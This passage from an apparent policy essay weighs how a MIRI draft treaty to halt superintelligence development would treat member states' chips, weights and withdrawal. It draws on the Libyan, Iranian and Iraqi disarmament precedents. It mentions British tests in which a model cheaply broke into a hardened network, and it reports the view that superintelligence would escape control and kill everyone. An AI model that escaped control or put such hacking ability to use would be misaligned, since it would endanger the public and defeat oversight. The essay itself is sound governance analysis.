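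Under the MIRI draft, only countries told to hand over all their chips would closely resemble Libya. These are members that break the rules, members that leave, and outsiders that other countries suspect of building superintelligence. Ordinary members would be more like Iran in 2015, which stored most of its centrifuges at home under inspection. The United States and China would decide whether a member had broken the rules, so a government on bad terms with either might worry that it could move from Iran's position to Libya's without doing anything wrong.

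A government that expects a freeze to lead to inspections, and inspections to lead to surrender, will resist even the freeze. Pauly's advice to attach separate penalties to separate demands would help. If the penalty for refusing an inspection were a ban on buying chips, and only proof of a forbidden training run could lead to an attack, a government could accept a freeze and inspections without feeling that it had already surrendered.

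### What a government could get back

Giving up AI chips is a real loss because they can be hard to replace. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries got rid of their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild. A rich country could recover much sooner if it could still buy chips.

Know-how is harder to remove. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, by the same estimate, and a few hundred of them are probably critical. The draft would have governments interview such people and track where they work, but they would keep their knowledge. A country with few such experts would find it harder to start again, especially if they emigrated once their work became illegal.

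Weights that developers have already published will also remain available. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using these models, so the draft only limits further training of them. It also exempts small groups of chips from inspection. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) if each takes one byte. Those chips could serve a ministry, though not a whole population. A government that surrendered its large data centers could therefore still use a strong model to find flaws in its own software or sort intelligence reports.

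So a government that agrees to limit AI gives up only the advantage the best models have over the ones anyone can download. Libya had no such fallback once it had given up its centrifuges. A broken promise does less harm to a government with a fallback, so it needs less trust to agree.

The same leftovers make verification harder, because other countries cannot be sure how much a government still has. This matters because, in the British tests, a finished model broke into a hardened network cheaply and with no further training. The MIRI draft mainly controls training. Scher and colleagues recognize that once models are dangerous to run, an agreement would also have to control their use, which would require more intrusive inspections. Models have moved closer to that point since they wrote.

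A successful agreement would also make secret copies more valuable. A stolen or hidden model falls behind within months while companies are racing, but it stays close to the best in the world if everyone stops developing new ones. A government ordered to delete its model therefore has the most reason to cheat when it expects the agreement to last.

All this suggests that an agreement should require countries to surrender chips, which inspectors can count, rather than delete model weights. A government that had honestly deleted its weights could not prove it, just as Iraq could not prove that it had secretly destroyed its weapons. The drawback is that every country would keep whatever dangerous models it already had. Negotiators would have to decide whether that is worse than demanding deletion and risking a dispute that lasts for years.

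### What a state keeps if the agreement fails

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments are more likely to sign an agreement if they have a plausible way to leave it, since their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke imagines China and the members of NATO signing an agreement to cap training computation for five years, while a new organization works out when it would be safe to raise the cap. If the signatories could not agree on the organization's proposals, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

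A member could also leave early on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose this period in case a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts building. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months, so members bound for much longer could lose their lead before they were free to respond. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a right to leave at all.

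The MIRI draft is far stricter. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to remove or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After that, other countries could still attack it if they had evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's departure from the NPT.

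These terms could give a nervous government a reason never to join. A country that stays out cannot buy more chips and risks an attack, but it keeps the chips it has. A country that joins and then leaves has to give up its chips and faces the same risk of attack.

The rules would also bind weak members more than strong ones. They would require the United States to surrender its chips if it left, but nobody could force it to. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. The United States has left such agreements before, withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, in 2002 and from the Iran deal in 2018.

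A weak state therefore has to consider what capabilities it would still have if a stronger one left the agreement. Iran could expand its enrichment after the Americans left the 2015 deal because its centrifuges were still in the country. The MIRI draft would give members similar protection, since large data centers would stay in place under their current owners. But it also allows for devices that would let the council disable chips remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might go further and install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. That arrangement is fair between two countries that each hold a switch, but a middle power whose chips the council could disable, and which could disable nobody else's, could not count on being able to resume AI development if the agreement collapsed.

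Letting every member keep working data centers also has a drawback, because a government that can restart more easily would give the others less warning. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run 100 times the legal limit in about 12 days.

### Whether restraint is a sacrifice at all

Scher and colleagues reject the assumption made so far that a government gives up some security when it limits its AI. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably escape control and kill everyone, including the people who built it. If they are right, a government that stops short of building it loses nothing it could have used safely. Nobody made a similar argument to Gaddafi, whose centrifuges might have provoked an attack but were not themselves a threat to him.

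The argument works only on governments that believe it, and even they may not act on it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that states increasingly associate AI with survival and will not pause unless they can confirm that their rivals have paused. It recommends rules that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human decision before any use of lethal force. Such rules would be easier to agree on, but they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

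*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) puts the chance that a treaty would restrain authoritarian governments at "essentially zero." Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign and cheat while the United States obeys, and they want Washington to deny chips to its rivals and develop AI as fast as it can. They are right that inspectors cannot count model weights, and that smugglers and cloud services have weakened the American chip controls. Their claim that computing capacity cannot be inspected is hard to accept, because satellites can spot the largest data centers. Their policy would also give America's rivals good reason to fear what the United States would do once it was far ahead.

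According to Delaney, Chinese leaders already fear that the United States might remove them from power if superintelligence made it dominant, since it has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that stood in its way. An American promise not to do so would not help much, because nothing could enforce it once the United States was dominant. The same commitment problem that discourages states from giving up weapons is here a reason to agree on AI limits before anyone wins the race. Delaney thinks that if China is worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

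A bargain of that kind would differ from the ones Iraq and Libya made because the United States and China would both be giving something up, both have nuclear weapons, and either could restart its work if the other cheated. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a similar view, that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other. In May 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to open government talks on AI. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, suggest that the two countries could come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" rather than only as competitors. They also warn that mistrust and the difficulty of verification make military questions hard to discuss, so a treaty is probably a long way off.

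An agreement between the United States and China would still be imposed on every other country by stronger ones, but it might benefit the governments that most fear being overthrown. Iran and North Korea have almost no chance of building superintelligence first and much to fear if the United States does. A limit that actually restrained the United States would protect them better than any data center of their own, but they would need a way to check that the United States was complying. Under the MIRI draft, any member could request an inspection of a suspected American site, but the United States could veto the request.
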